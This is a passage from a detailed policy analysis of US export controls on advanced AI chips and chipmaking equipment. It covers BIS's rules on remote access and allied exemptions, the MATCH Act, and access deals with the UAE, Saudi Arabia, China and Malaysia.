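BIS has a strong hold over an American chip supplier, which it can fine. It has much less over a data centre owner in Jakarta who bought servers second-hand and doesn't plan to buy any more. The rule therefore adds a threat against the owner's government. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that the Commerce Department will look out for countries that "tolerate evasion" and will consider a range of consequences:

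- Import restrictions would make it harder for the country to sell to the United States. The EAR deal with exports, so the government would have to use other legal powers for this.
- New licence requirements would slow the country's purchases of advanced chips. This is the easiest step, because the Commerce Secretary can already add countries to the five that joined the licence list in November.
- A lower status in the US export control system could affect trade in many goods besides AI chips, since the EAR use the Country Groups for other products too.
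- Entity List designations and temporary export bans would fall on the foreign companies and people involved, so they are the most closely aimed at whoever broke the rule.

A data centre owner might decide that rent from Chinese customers is worth the risk of losing American supplies. The owner's government has much more to lose, and exporters of unrelated goods such as furniture or palm oil would have good reason to complain to their ministers.

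It is less clear what those ministers could do. Renting computing power to a Chinese company is generally legal in third countries. Customs officers can count servers as they arrive, and Malaysia's plan to make data centres disclose their chip imports would help, but neither shows who is using the servers. To enforce another country's rule, a government would have to make data centres report their customers and the customers' owners. For most governments in Southeast Asia, this would also mean acting against companies from China, their largest trading partner. The rule's summary also does not specify how much a government must do to avoid "tolerating" evasion.

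As of early December 2026, BIS is not known to have penalised any country under this provision, but it has used the Entity List against companies. On 23 November it listed Megaspeed and six related businesses in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including Alibaba's subsidiary Apex. These were the first additions of any kind since October 2025, according to The Business Times. Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal* reports that officials had been investigating since 2024 and that BIS cited a significant risk that the companies would be involved in diverting chips. That reason concerned the companies, not their governments. The case is still open, and the Justice and Commerce departments said in November that they would pursue any criminal conduct by Megaspeed, The Business Times reports. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will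 challenge the decision.

The listing may also have changed less than it seemed to. HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, who used to work on export controls at the US National Security Council, said it would have no effect because BIS had not applied a foreign direct product rule to Megaspeed. In his view, the company could still receive chips made outside the United States unless another US rule covered them. Other rules seem to cover the most advanced chips. BIS has kept a separate foreign direct product rule for these chips that applies worldwide, according to National Law Review, and suppliers already need a licence to provide them to a non-American company in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand. If so, the listing's main effect for these chips is to change the licence review policy from case by case to a presumption of denial.

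### The dispute over BIS's authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of goods, software and technology. Renting out computing power is a service, and BIS used to advise that such services were outside the EAR because "the service provider is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" (quoted by WilmerHale). WilmerHale thinks BIS now appears to claim wider authority than before.

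BIS calls the new control a logical extension of existing ones. The argument is fairly persuasive for new shipments, because § 744.24 requires a licence to send a chip to a data centre, and export controls have long depended on what the recipient will do with an item. It is weaker for chips that reached a data centre years ago. When the Spanish company accepts its second Chinese customer, it provides only computing time, and BIS has to call this a transfer of hardware to bring it under the statute.

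BIS also weakened its own case by supporting the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access through cloud services. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed the new law. The bill's history would help anyone challenging the rule, although an agency can support a bill simply to remove doubt about a power it believes it already has. A challenge would still be difficult because the 2018 statute exempts BIS from most of the court review that other agencies face.

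The agencies seem to have disagreed about issuing the rule. BIS announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an odd statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. WilmerHale takes the statement as a sign of a split within the government.

#### Did the 2023 rule already cover renting?

BIS also claims in the preamble to the new rule that the 2023 headquarters rule was never limited to companies that receive chips. In its reading, chips are also "for" a Chinese company that buys them directly or indirectly, or that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power.

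This test is separate from the 12 million TPP limit and can apply to much smaller arrangements. If a Thai data centre with 100 H100s rents 60 of them to one Chinese company, it provides about 950,000 TPP, or 8% of the limit, so § 744.24 does not apply. The 2023 rule does, because the company uses 60% of the data centre. If a data centre with 100,000 H100s rented 10,000 to the same company, it would exceed the limit and § 744.24 would apply, but the 2023 rule would not, because the company would use only 10% of the data centre.

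The wording gives BIS some support. The 2023 rule covers chips "for an entity", which is broader than chips sent to one, and BIS wrote it partly because of Chinese companies' access through third countries. But BIS had advised that computing services were not subject to the EAR, and the text of the rule does not mention a 50% test. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* describes the claim as a retroactive prohibition and predicts that it will surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia. If a 50% share had always mattered, one would expect BIS to have told the data centres that were building their businesses around Chinese customers. This was BIS's second such announcement in six months, after it told exporters in May 2026 that the headquarters requirement for subsidiaries had been in force all along.

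Holland & Knight reports that BIS wants companies that broke the rule under this reading to disclose the violation voluntarily. A data centre that has rented most of its chips to one Chinese company since 2024, and is over the new limit, must get a licence by February to continue. But its application would give BIS evidence of what BIS now regards as a past violation.

#### Legislation

Congress could settle the question of authority. The Remote Access Security Act had some bipartisan support but had not become law by mid-November 2026, according to WilmerHale. Lawmakers have since tried to attach other chip bills to the annual defence bill. A revised version of one, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently stop Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely, according to Lau and colleagues. The Republican Speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both supported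 adding chip restrictions, but the text was still under negotiation as of 1 December. The Remote Access Security Act was not among the four bills whose provisions Lau and colleagues name. If Congress does not pass it before the new session opens in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

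## Exemptions for states that run matching controls

Chinese companies would have less need to rent or smuggle foreign chips if Chinese factories could make enough advanced chips, but the factories need machines that only a few countries make. The United States has claimed legal control over many machines made abroad, but has exempted countries that it expects to run their own controls. In this section, an outside state is a country that supplies chips or chipmaking machines but has no such exemption.

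### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The older way to coordinate these controls is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996 and has 42 participating states. It covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Participants agree on a list of items, and each controls them under its own law. For example, BIS revised the US control list in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2016 Plenary Agreements Implementation* to match what participants had agreed in December 2016.

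Participants have few other obligations to each other. They report some of the export licences they refuse, and they tell the others if they approve a sale that another participant recently refused. But one government's refusal doesn't bind the rest. States that don't take part face no embargo. China, for example, doesn't take part, but a Dutch company can sell it a listed machine if the Dutch government grants a licence.

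Changing the list requires consensus, so Russia, as a participant, can block any proposal. Western governments have therefore struggled to add items since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia would also have little reason to help them restrict sales to China.

Wolf and Weinstein argue that the four main multilateral export control regimes can't deal with current security and human rights problems, and that a new regime could take many years to create. They want allies to agree in the meantime on the legal powers and resources each country's export control agency needs to impose controls outside the regimes. BIS imposed such controls in September 2024 on items that several partners already controlled but the relevant regime did not.

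### Machines made outside the United States

BIS found that Chinese companies of concern were still buying foreign chipmaking machines that depended on American technology. In December 2024 it responded with a foreign direct product rule for this equipment, published in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule covers specified types of machine going to Macau or a D:5 country if the machine is a direct product of certain American technology, was made in a factory that depends on such technology, or contains a part from such a factory.

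The condition about parts makes the rule very broad. Modern machines contain chips, and BIS presumes that any chip's manufacturer used at least one tool that depends on American technology. A supplier must therefore treat even a single chip in its machine as a warning sign that the rule applies. Covington, a law firm, calls the condition a new approach for rules of this kind.

BIS then exempted exporters in 33 countries from the licence requirement. These are every EU member except Cyprus and Malta, plus Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Israel are not on the list. The list was still in the regulations a year later, in CustomsMobile's copy of *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742*, dated December 2025.

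BIS says it exempts these countries because their governments belong to multilateral export control regimes and have the authority to control the most important machines. The exemption doesn't require them to have used that authority. Membership doesn't fully explain the list, since South Korea takes part in Wassenaar and is not exempt, while Iceland is exempt but belongs only to other regimes.

A second way to qualify does depend on matching the American rules. An exporter in any country needs no US licence if its government has put the machine on its own control list and applies the same licence review policy as BIS. Companies can ask BIS for an advisory opinion on whether a country's controls are equivalent.

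#### A Dutch machine and a South Korean one

Suppose a Dutch company and a South Korean company make similar machines for depositing thin films on silicon wafers, and the rule covers this type of machine. Each machine contains a chip made with American equipment. A Chinese factory that produces advanced chips orders one machine from each company.

Unless South Korea has equivalent controls, the Korean company needs a US licence, which BIS will presumptively deny. The Dutch company needs no US licence, only a Dutch one if the machine is on the Dutch control list.

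South Korea could remove the US licence requirement by adopting the same controls, but this would do little for the company. The South Korean government would then decide on the application instead of BIS. For its controls to count as equivalent, it would have to be as strict as BIS, so it would probably refuse and the company would still lose the sale. The Dutch company may be able to make the sale because its exemption doesn't depend on the Netherlands matching US policy. Exporters therefore benefit much more from their country being on the list than from the exemption for equivalent controls.

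The exemption depends on where the exporter is located, so the Dutch company would lose it by shipping the machine from a factory in Singapore. A Chinese-owned company in Rotterdam can't use it either.

A second rule, issued at the same time, covers a wider range of equipment in transactions involving certain Chinese companies on the Entity List. Covington initially counted 16 of them, including affiliates of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Exporters in the 33 countries are again mostly exempt, but they can need a US licence for some equipment once it is in China. For example, the Dutch company needs a licence if it keeps such a machine in a Shanghai warehouse and later finds a buyer among these SMIC affiliates. It doesn't need one to move the machine from the warehouse to the buyer's factory if that factory was already the intended user when the machine left the Netherlands.

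BIS exempted no country from its new controls on high-bandwidth memory. South Korean suppliers need a US licence to send it to China, with a presumption of denial if the customer is Chinese. They can use a narrow exception for less advanced memory that they ship directly to a packaging site, where another company combines it with a processor.

### License Exception Implemented Export Controls

BIS has tied another exemption more closely to partner governments' own export controls. Its September 2024 rule required licences to export items including quantum computers, some chipmaking equipment and metal 3D printers. Mondaq's *BIS Adopts Additional Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor and Additive Manufacturing Technologies* notes that the requirement applied even to Canada, Britain and Australia. But License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) lifts the requirement, item by item, for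 countries that BIS finds have comparable controls.

The IEC mainly helps a partner's companies buy American goods, while the December list helps them sell their own machines to China. The regulation, *Implemented Export Control (IEC)*, also lets companies re-export an item from one eligible country to another. For example, a Finnish company could pass an American quantum computer to a Norwegian buyer without asking BIS.

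BIS lists the eligible countries in *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024). In the December 2024 version, Britain, Finland, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway were eligible for every item. Japan was eligible for quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment, but not for metal 3D printers. South Korea and Taiwan were not eligible for any item.

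This gives governments a small but clear incentive to adopt matching controls. They can see which items they would have to control and what their companies would get in return. BIS added the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovenia to the table within three months of the rule.

### Chip designers

Countries matter differently for companies that design chips and pay a factory to make them. In late 2024, the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made chip inside a Huawei AI processor, although US rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC since 2020. A few months later, BIS added checks for chip factories and packaging companies in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The Remote Access Rule of November 2026 made these checks stricter.

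Only chip designers from Taiwan or a country in Country Group A:1 or A:5 can qualify as "authorized". BIS grants "approved" status to designers individually. The law firm Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for unapproved designers elsewhere, including in Israel.

Group A:1 consists of the Wassenaar participants, except Russia and a few others. Israel is not a participant, although its law uses the Wassenaar list of dual-use goods. It could join only if every current participant, including Russia, agreed. Taiwan is not a participant either, but BIS added it to the designer rule by name. BIS could do the same for Israel, so the position of Israeli designers depends more on a US decision than on which goods Israel controls.

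The three exemptions favour different countries:

| Country | Exempt from the December 2024 machine rule by name? | Items eligible under the IEC, December 2024 | Can its chip designers be "authorized"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Yes | All | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | Some | Yes |
| South Korea | No | None | Yes |
| Taiwan | No | None | Yes |
| Israel | No | None | No |

### How closely the Netherlands and Japan match US rules

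ASML has never delivered one of its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the Dutch government stopped the first sale in 2019 under heavy US pressure. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece by amuse on X, says the United States could not legally stop the sale itself because the machine had too little American content. US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo instead took the matter to the Dutch prime minister, and officials showed the Dutch an American intelligence assessment.

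Japan and the Netherlands extended their controls after reaching an understanding with the United States in early 2023, though neither named China in its rules. In July, Japan began requiring licences to export 23 types of chipmaking equipment, with simpler procedures for friendly countries. In September, the Netherlands began requiring licences to export ASML's more advanced immersion machines, which print finer patterns by shining deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a layer of water.

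The Dutch rules at first left out two older immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. In October 2023, BIS claimed control over exports of these machines to advanced Chinese factories, however little American content they had, unless the exporting country controlled them itself. The Netherlands added them to its list in September 2024, and ASML told shareholders that it would now seek licences from the Dutch government instead of the American one. The Dutch government added some measuring and inspection equipment to the list in April 2025.

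Dutch and Japanese controls still differ from American ones in some ways. US officials start from a presumption that they will deny licences for the most sensitive equipment bound for advanced Chinese factories, while the Dutch and Japanese governments decide each application individually. The Dutch company ASML still services machines in China, including repairs and software updates, whereas American companies generally need a licence to support advanced factories there. Chipmakers rely on this support to keep production running, so it can matter as much as new sales.

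IO+ reports that Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that more than 300 are probably in use. Chinese factories can use them to make Huawei's Ascend AI chips by exposing each wafer several times, although this is expensive and makes more of the chips faulty. Many of the machines probably make ordinary chips for cars and appliances, so the total overstates how much the differences in controls have helped Chinese AI companies.

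### The MATCH Act

Some members of Congress from both parties want to make allies close these gaps. They introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act on 2 April 2026, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. Senator Pete Ricketts, its lead sponsor in the Senate, argues that stronger US controls put American companies at a disadvantage (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026).

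*Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the bill would require licences for new machines and for servicing at designated Chinese factories, and that the policy would be to deny them. The bill covers all immersion DUV machines. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that an amendment removed a blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, which carve patterns into very cold wafers. The list could grow, because the text from the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) would require US agencies to look for more machines and factories to control within 90 days, and then every year for five years.

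The Senate version gives negotiations with allies 150 days, which officials could extend by up to 90. The Commerce Department would then have to impose its own controls on foreign machines if an ally had not matched US rules, diplomatic options were exhausted and further delay would seriously harm national security. The House version sets a 240-day limit, the same as the Senate's maximum. It also bars officials from using a waiver to accept allied rules that have less practical effect than US rules, amuse on X reports.

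The House committee approved the bill in April by 36 votes to 8. Its supporters have since tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, but it had not become law by early December. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times quoted the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, as saying that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Dutch prime minister Rob Jetten planned to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

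### Do the exemptions reward alignment?

License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) is the best evidence that exemptions depend on a state's own controls rather than its power over the chip supply chain. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made New Zealand and Slovenia, which have little such power, eligible for the items where it found their controls comparable. Japan has far more power, but it was still not eligible for every item. BIS's treatment of the two older ASML machines also supports this, since it had said in advance that it would give up control of them if the Netherlands adopted its own controls.

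The December list is harder to explain this way. BIS exempted the Netherlands and Japan from the start, although their controls were weaker than its own in some respects. BIS could make ASML apply for US licences by taking the Netherlands off the list, but the Dutch government could respond by cooperating less on China or restricting exports, and American chipmakers and TSMC have no other source of EUV machines. On this reading, the Netherlands is exempt because it could retaliate.

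Bargaining power explains only part of the list of exempt states. Latvia and Iceland have almost none in this industry but are exempt. South Korea has a great deal, because AI chips are of little use without high-bandwidth memory, but it got no exemption for either machines or memory. The list looks more like a group of governments that BIS trusts to act when asked. That is a weaker condition than having matching rules, so governments on the list have less reason to adopt them.

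The MATCH Act would make the exemption depend on results. Amuse on X argues that this would weaken the president's bargaining position, because Congress would decide in advance which Dutch offers he could accept. Current law only requires him to seek allied controls consistent with American ones "to the extent possible". The bill's supporters can reply that the Netherlands added the two older machines to its controls after BIS had set a clear condition. But that concession was much smaller than what the bill seeks. Zhang reports that ASML expects about 20% of its sales this year to come from China, and the bill would affect both new machines and the servicing of old ones.

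If the bill passed, the Dutch government would be in the same position as South Korea's. It could keep control over ASML's licences only by refusing the sales that the United States would otherwise block. The Commerce Department would struggle to enforce the bill without Dutch help, because ASML builds its machines in the Netherlands and its engineers service them in China.

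## Bilateral deals that grant access on conditions

The Netherlands can bargain over US controls because American chipmakers need ASML's machines. Most governments that want advanced chips have nothing comparable to offer, so they have offered investment, tighter security or trade concessions. In this section, an outside state is one where buyers generally need a US licence to receive advanced chips because of their location. A few such states have obtained easier terms, sometimes only for particular companies.

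### The United Arab Emirates

President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, two days after BIS announced it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The US and UAE governments presented a plan for an AI campus with 5 gigawatts of power, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and American companies would run much of the computing. Press reports at the time said the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. In return, the UAE promised to bring its technology security rules closer to American ones and to fund data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

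Exporters still needed licences to ship chips under the plan because the UAE was in Country Group D:4, and the licences were slow to arrive. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had brought the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to the UAE under earlier licences. It had received permission in September for the equivalent of 60,400 more. Later in November, the Commerce Department allowed G42 itself to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. The department said G42 would have to meet strict security and reporting requirements, but it did not publish them.

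G42's licence covered 35,000 chips, or 1.89 billion TPP at about 54,000 TPP per chip. That is more for one company than the Diffusion Rule would have allowed the whole UAE, even with a doubled quota. But it is only about a third of what G42 would have received each year under the plan reported in the press.

G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment and sell its Chinese investments before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. The US government had been worried about G42's ties to China, and the company could take these steps without a change in Emirati law.

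#### The approved list

In July 2026, BIS moved the UAE to the more favorable country group A:5 through *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026). The rule removed the UAE from D:4 and from D:3, which lists countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons. The UAE was the first Arab state to get A:5 status, according to *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026).

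For most countries, a place in A:5 would mean that exporters no longer needed a destination licence for AI chips. BIS made an exception for the UAE. As Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains, BIS still enforces a licence requirement there unless it has approved the company receiving the chips and every end user. The treatment of a buyer in the UAE therefore depends on whether it is on a list:

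| Buyer in the UAE | Can it receive advanced chips without a licence? |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes |
| G42 and its cloud business, Core42 | Yes, until 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | No, but BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | No, unless BIS approves them |

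BIS says that if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by their deadline, they will have to apply to stay on the list. It does not define what this involves. Moving the headquarters might be enough, or BIS might also expect a change of ownership. The deadline also gives the US government a chance to reconsider after seeing how the companies have used their chips.

If G42 moved its headquarters to the United States, it could also use the exclusion for American companies in Malaysia and the other four countries that BIS added in November 2026. The UAE's exemption is narrower because it covers only the American companies that BIS has listed. CoreWeave, an American cloud company not on the list, could receive chips for a data centre in Malaysia without a licence but would need one in Abu Dhabi.

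Unlisted companies can ask BIS for approval. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and BIS then has five days to tell the company. The Federal Register notice gives no threshold that guarantees approval. BIS says it will consider an applicant's record and ability to comply when deciding on Strategic Trade Authorization, a separate licence exception for military and other sensitive goods. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* notes that G42 and Core42 can receive chips without a licence but cannot use that exception.

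Listed companies still have to follow the rules on end uses and end users. If G42 installed all 35,000 GB300s in one data centre, it could rent only 222 of them (about 0.6%) to Chinese companies without exceeding the Remote Access Rule's limit of 12 million TPP.

BIS attributed the upgrade to the UAE's military cooperation with the United States, its export control system, its work with a BIS officer stationed in the country and its more than $1 trillion of investment in the American economy. It is hard to tell which of these the UAE needed to qualify. Another government could copy its export control system without knowing whether that would have been enough without the investment and the military partnership.

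#### Did the Remote Access Rule change the UAE's position?

Legal commentaries describe the November rule's effect on the UAE differently. Holland & Knight list the UAE among the destinations with a new licence requirement, with an exception for preapproved companies. Morrison Foerster and National Law Review name only Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, as the Bureau of Industry and Security does in its summary of the rule.

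In practice, both the requirement and the list of approved companies date from July. The confusion probably comes from how BIS wrote the July rule. The regulations cover the most powerful data-centre chips in one clause and less powerful ones in another. Akin Gump's *BIS Upgrades the UAE from Country Group D to Country Group A* points out that BIS amended only the clause on less powerful chips. For the most powerful chips, BIS relied on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement, which was still in the regulations, and announced that it would keep enforcing that requirement in the UAE.

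The November rule removed that worldwide requirement. The UAE was no longer in a D group, so BIS had to name it separately to keep the requirement in place for the most powerful chips. Holland & Knight are therefore probably describing new wording for an existing restriction, while the other firms list only the countries whose buyers face a new one.

The gap in the July text also mattered to exporters. The amended clause permitted only less powerful chips, so a company that sent GB300s to G42 in August had to rely on BIS's explanation of the rule. BIS was unlikely to punish anyone for following its own explanation, but a lender financing a billion-dollar data centre would want more certainty.

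### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia made a similar bargain but has not received the same status. During Trump's visit to Riyadh in May 2025, Saudi Arabia promised to invest $600 billion in the United States. The Saudi sovereign wealth fund had just launched an AI company, Humain, and Nvidia said it would supply Humain with several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s. AMD announced a separate plan with Humain for up to 500 megawatts of computing capacity.

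These commercial plans still depended on US licences. Six months later, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington and raised the investment promise to nearly $1 trillion. The two governments signed an AI partnership, and the Commerce Department authorised Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, with the same limit and the same kind of unpublished security and reporting conditions as for G42.

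The licence covered Nvidia's first planned delivery, with 17,000 chips to spare, but Humain will need more licences to get the several hundred thousand chips in the full plan. US officials can therefore check how Humain is using earlier chips before they approve the next order. Saudi Arabia, however, could make large investments and then not receive the later chips.

Neither government publishes how many chips have been delivered under these licences. US law generally keeps licence records confidential, so outsiders depend on statements from companies, which tend to announce orders more prominently than deliveries.

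The main difference between the two Gulf states is that, since July 2026, an approved company in the UAE has been able to place repeated orders without asking BIS, whereas Humain needs a licence for its purchases in Saudi Arabia, which is in group D:4. Applications for such countries carry a presumption of approval, so Humain's have a good chance, but Humain can't be sure when its orders will be delivered.

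The Commerce Department withdrew its draft tying large chip purchases to investment. Investment is still negotiated deal by deal, and no published scale shows how much is required for access to a given number of chips.

### China

The deals with the Gulf states let partners buy chips that the United States is willing to sell them. In China's case, the US government has let companies sell chips that US rules were meant to withhold. It has placed the conditions mainly on the sellers and their customers, and the Chinese government has accepted no obligation about how its companies use the chips.

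#### The H20 and the 15% payment

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market and kept its computing power below the limits in the October 2023 rule. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell even this chip to China, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion on unsold stock and purchase commitments. In July officials promised to grant licences, and linked the change to trade talks in which China had agreed to ease its restrictions on exports of rare-earth magnets.

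In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from licensed sales of AI chips to China. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had not published a regulation requiring the payment. Without a regulation, it was unclear when the money was due, who would collect it or what would happen if Nvidia refused to pay.

The arrangement was also legally doubtful. The Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging a fee in connection with a licence application, and the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The government could have argued that the companies paid voluntarily, but that would have been hard to defend if officials would not have granted the licences without the payments.

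Few chips reached China under the deal. Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter ending in October 2025, less than 0.1% of its revenue. The US government had begun issuing licences by then, but Chinese officials had questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it. A US licence only allows a sale, which the Chinese government can still prevent.

#### The H200 and the 25% tariff

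In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the United States received 25%. The H200 is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20 by TPP. In January 2026 BIS implemented the licensing part of this decision by replacing its presumption of denial with case-by-case review, subject to the certifications and quantity cap described in the opening section.

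The government chose a different way to collect the money this time. On 14 January, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of a narrow group of advanced chips, including the H200. He used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports for national security reasons. Chips for use in American data centres are exempt.

An import tariff can raise money from sales to China because of the route that the chips have to take:

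1. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan.
2. The seller brings them into the United States and pays the tariff on their import value.
3. An independent American laboratory tests a sample from the shipment.
4. The exporter sends the chips to China under a BIS licence.

Nvidia could avoid the tariff by shipping chips straight from Taiwan to China, but it would then lose the case-by-case review under the January licensing rule. The rule therefore keeps the chips on a route where customs officers can collect the tariff.

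This arrangement is easier to defend legally than the H20 payment, because it has a published legal basis and the charge is formally a tax on imports. A challenger could still argue that it is in effect an export tax, since the exemptions cover most chips that stay in the country and the tariff falls largely on chips that will leave again.

The new terms did not lead to quick deliveries either. In January, the press reported that Chinese customs officials had been told to keep H200s out, and then that the government had conditionally approved some purchases. In late February, Nvidia told investors that it had US permission to sell small amounts but had earned no revenue from them yet. It did not know whether China would let the chips in.

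This makes the policy change hard to judge by its effect on Chinese computing power, at least in its first months. China gained the option to buy better chips, and its officials could limit imports to protect demand for Huawei's chips or allow more if domestic production fell short. Other governments also learned that the United States might relax a control it had described as vital to its security.

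### Export-control clauses in trade agreements

The United States has also used tariffs to persuade partners to adopt its export controls. On 26 October 2025, Malaysia signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with the United States. In it, Malaysia agreed to align with American export controls and to prevent its companies from undermining them by supplying goods that American companies may not sell. Cambodia signed an agreement with a similar clause on the same day.

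If the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted another type of chip, Malaysia would face pressure to restrict its own exports too, including to China. That would go much further than checking whether American chips leave the country.

Malaysia mainly received better tariff treatment in return. The United States set a tariff of 19% on most Malaysian goods and exempted some products. It did not promise Malaysia any quantity of AI chips or a particular licence review policy.

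The bargain became much weaker in February 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law behind these tariffs did not authorise them. Malaysia had signed the agreement but not yet brought it into force, so it was not yet bound, and Malaysian officials have since questioned whether the bargain still stands. The US government can use other laws to impose tariffs, but those laws have different procedures and limits.

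Malaysia was on the licence list in November 2026 despite having signed the agreement. The agreement may still help chip buyers. Officials weigh a listed country's controls when they review applications, so if Malaysia aligned its controls with American ones, exporters could cite this in support of a sale. But the agreement does not entitle them to a favourable decision.

Malaysia signed a clause on aligning with US export controls and faced a new licence requirement a year later, while the UAE promised investment and closer security cooperation and got a higher status and a list of approved buyers. BIS had reasons to treat them differently, given the reported diversion of chips through Southeast Asia and the UAE's close military ties with the United States. Still, a government comparing the two cases would have little reason to think that signing an export-control clause was the best way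 to get chips.

### The American AI Exports Program

In July 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program. Under the programme, groups of companies propose packages of chips, data centres, AI models, security and applications for foreign customers. The government can support selected packages with diplomacy, loans and loan guarantees.

Such a package could be useful to a government that wants a national AI system but lacks the expertise to assemble one. American companies also benefit, because a customer that buys the whole system is less likely to use Chinese chips or models.

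Trump's order requires participants in the programme to comply with US export controls, so a package for a Saudi company would still need a licence for its advanced chips. Official support might make approval more likely, but it does not change the review policy.

Who owns a data centre can matter more than whether it is part of a package. Suppose an American cloud company and a Brazilian telephone company offer the same computing services to a ministry in Brasília. Only the Brazilian company's supplier has to wait for a destination licence, so the ministry would get its computing sooner from the American company, even if the programme supported both proposals.

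### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to coordinate investment and security across the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Its founding text is a declaration rather than a treaty. Signatories include Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Britain and Australia. Qatar, the UAE and India joined in early 2026.

Members have not received a general exemption from chip licences. Singapore was among the first to sign, yet BIS added it to the licence list eleven months later. Israeli chip designers still cannot qualify as "authorized" under the Remote Access Rule. Buyers in India need no destination licence, but neither do buyers in many countries that have not joined.

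Signing Pax Silica does not seem to explain why BIS raised the UAE's status six months later. Qatar signed in the same month as the UAE and got no comparable upgrade. BIS based its decision on the May 2025 framework, military ties between the US and the UAE, and the UAE's export controls, and did not mention Pax Silica.

Membership may still help indirectly. Officials who meet regularly can resolve disputes about a shipment more easily, and joint projects could give the US government a reason to approve a licence. These benefits would be hard to see from outside. A government that wants to know whether its companies can buy chips should check the Country Groups and the licence rules rather than the list of signatories.

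### How the deals compare

The arrangements differ in how much of their content is public, what each side can do if the other breaks its word, and whether another state could get the same terms:

| Arrangement | Are the terms public? | Can either side enforce them? | Could another state get them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | The approved list is public, but conditions in individual licences are not | BIS can remove buyers; the rule gives the UAE no right to supply | Only by negotiating with the United States |
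| Saudi Arabia | The quantity is public, but the detailed conditions are not | BIS can suspend or revoke licences; Saudi Arabia can slow its investment | Its companies can apply for licences, but approval on this scale is likely to need political support |
| China, H20 | The 15% rate is public, but no regulation sets it out | Neither side has a clear legal means | No standing offer exists |
| China, H200 | Yes | BIS can refuse licences and customs can collect the tariff; China can block imports | The conditions are specific to China and Macau |
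| Malaysia | Yes | The United States could withdraw tariff benefits, but the original tariffs have lost their legal basis | Cambodia accepted a similar clause |

Although China is the main target of the controls, the written terms for exports to it are among the clearest. Any exporter can read the certifications, the testing requirement and the cap in the January rule. G42 and Humain are supposed to be trusted buyers, but their competitors cannot see what security measures they accepted. Some secrecy makes sense, since a full description of a data centre's defences would help attackers. Secrecy about investment conditions is harder to justify, because another government would need to know them before deciding whether it could afford a similar deal.

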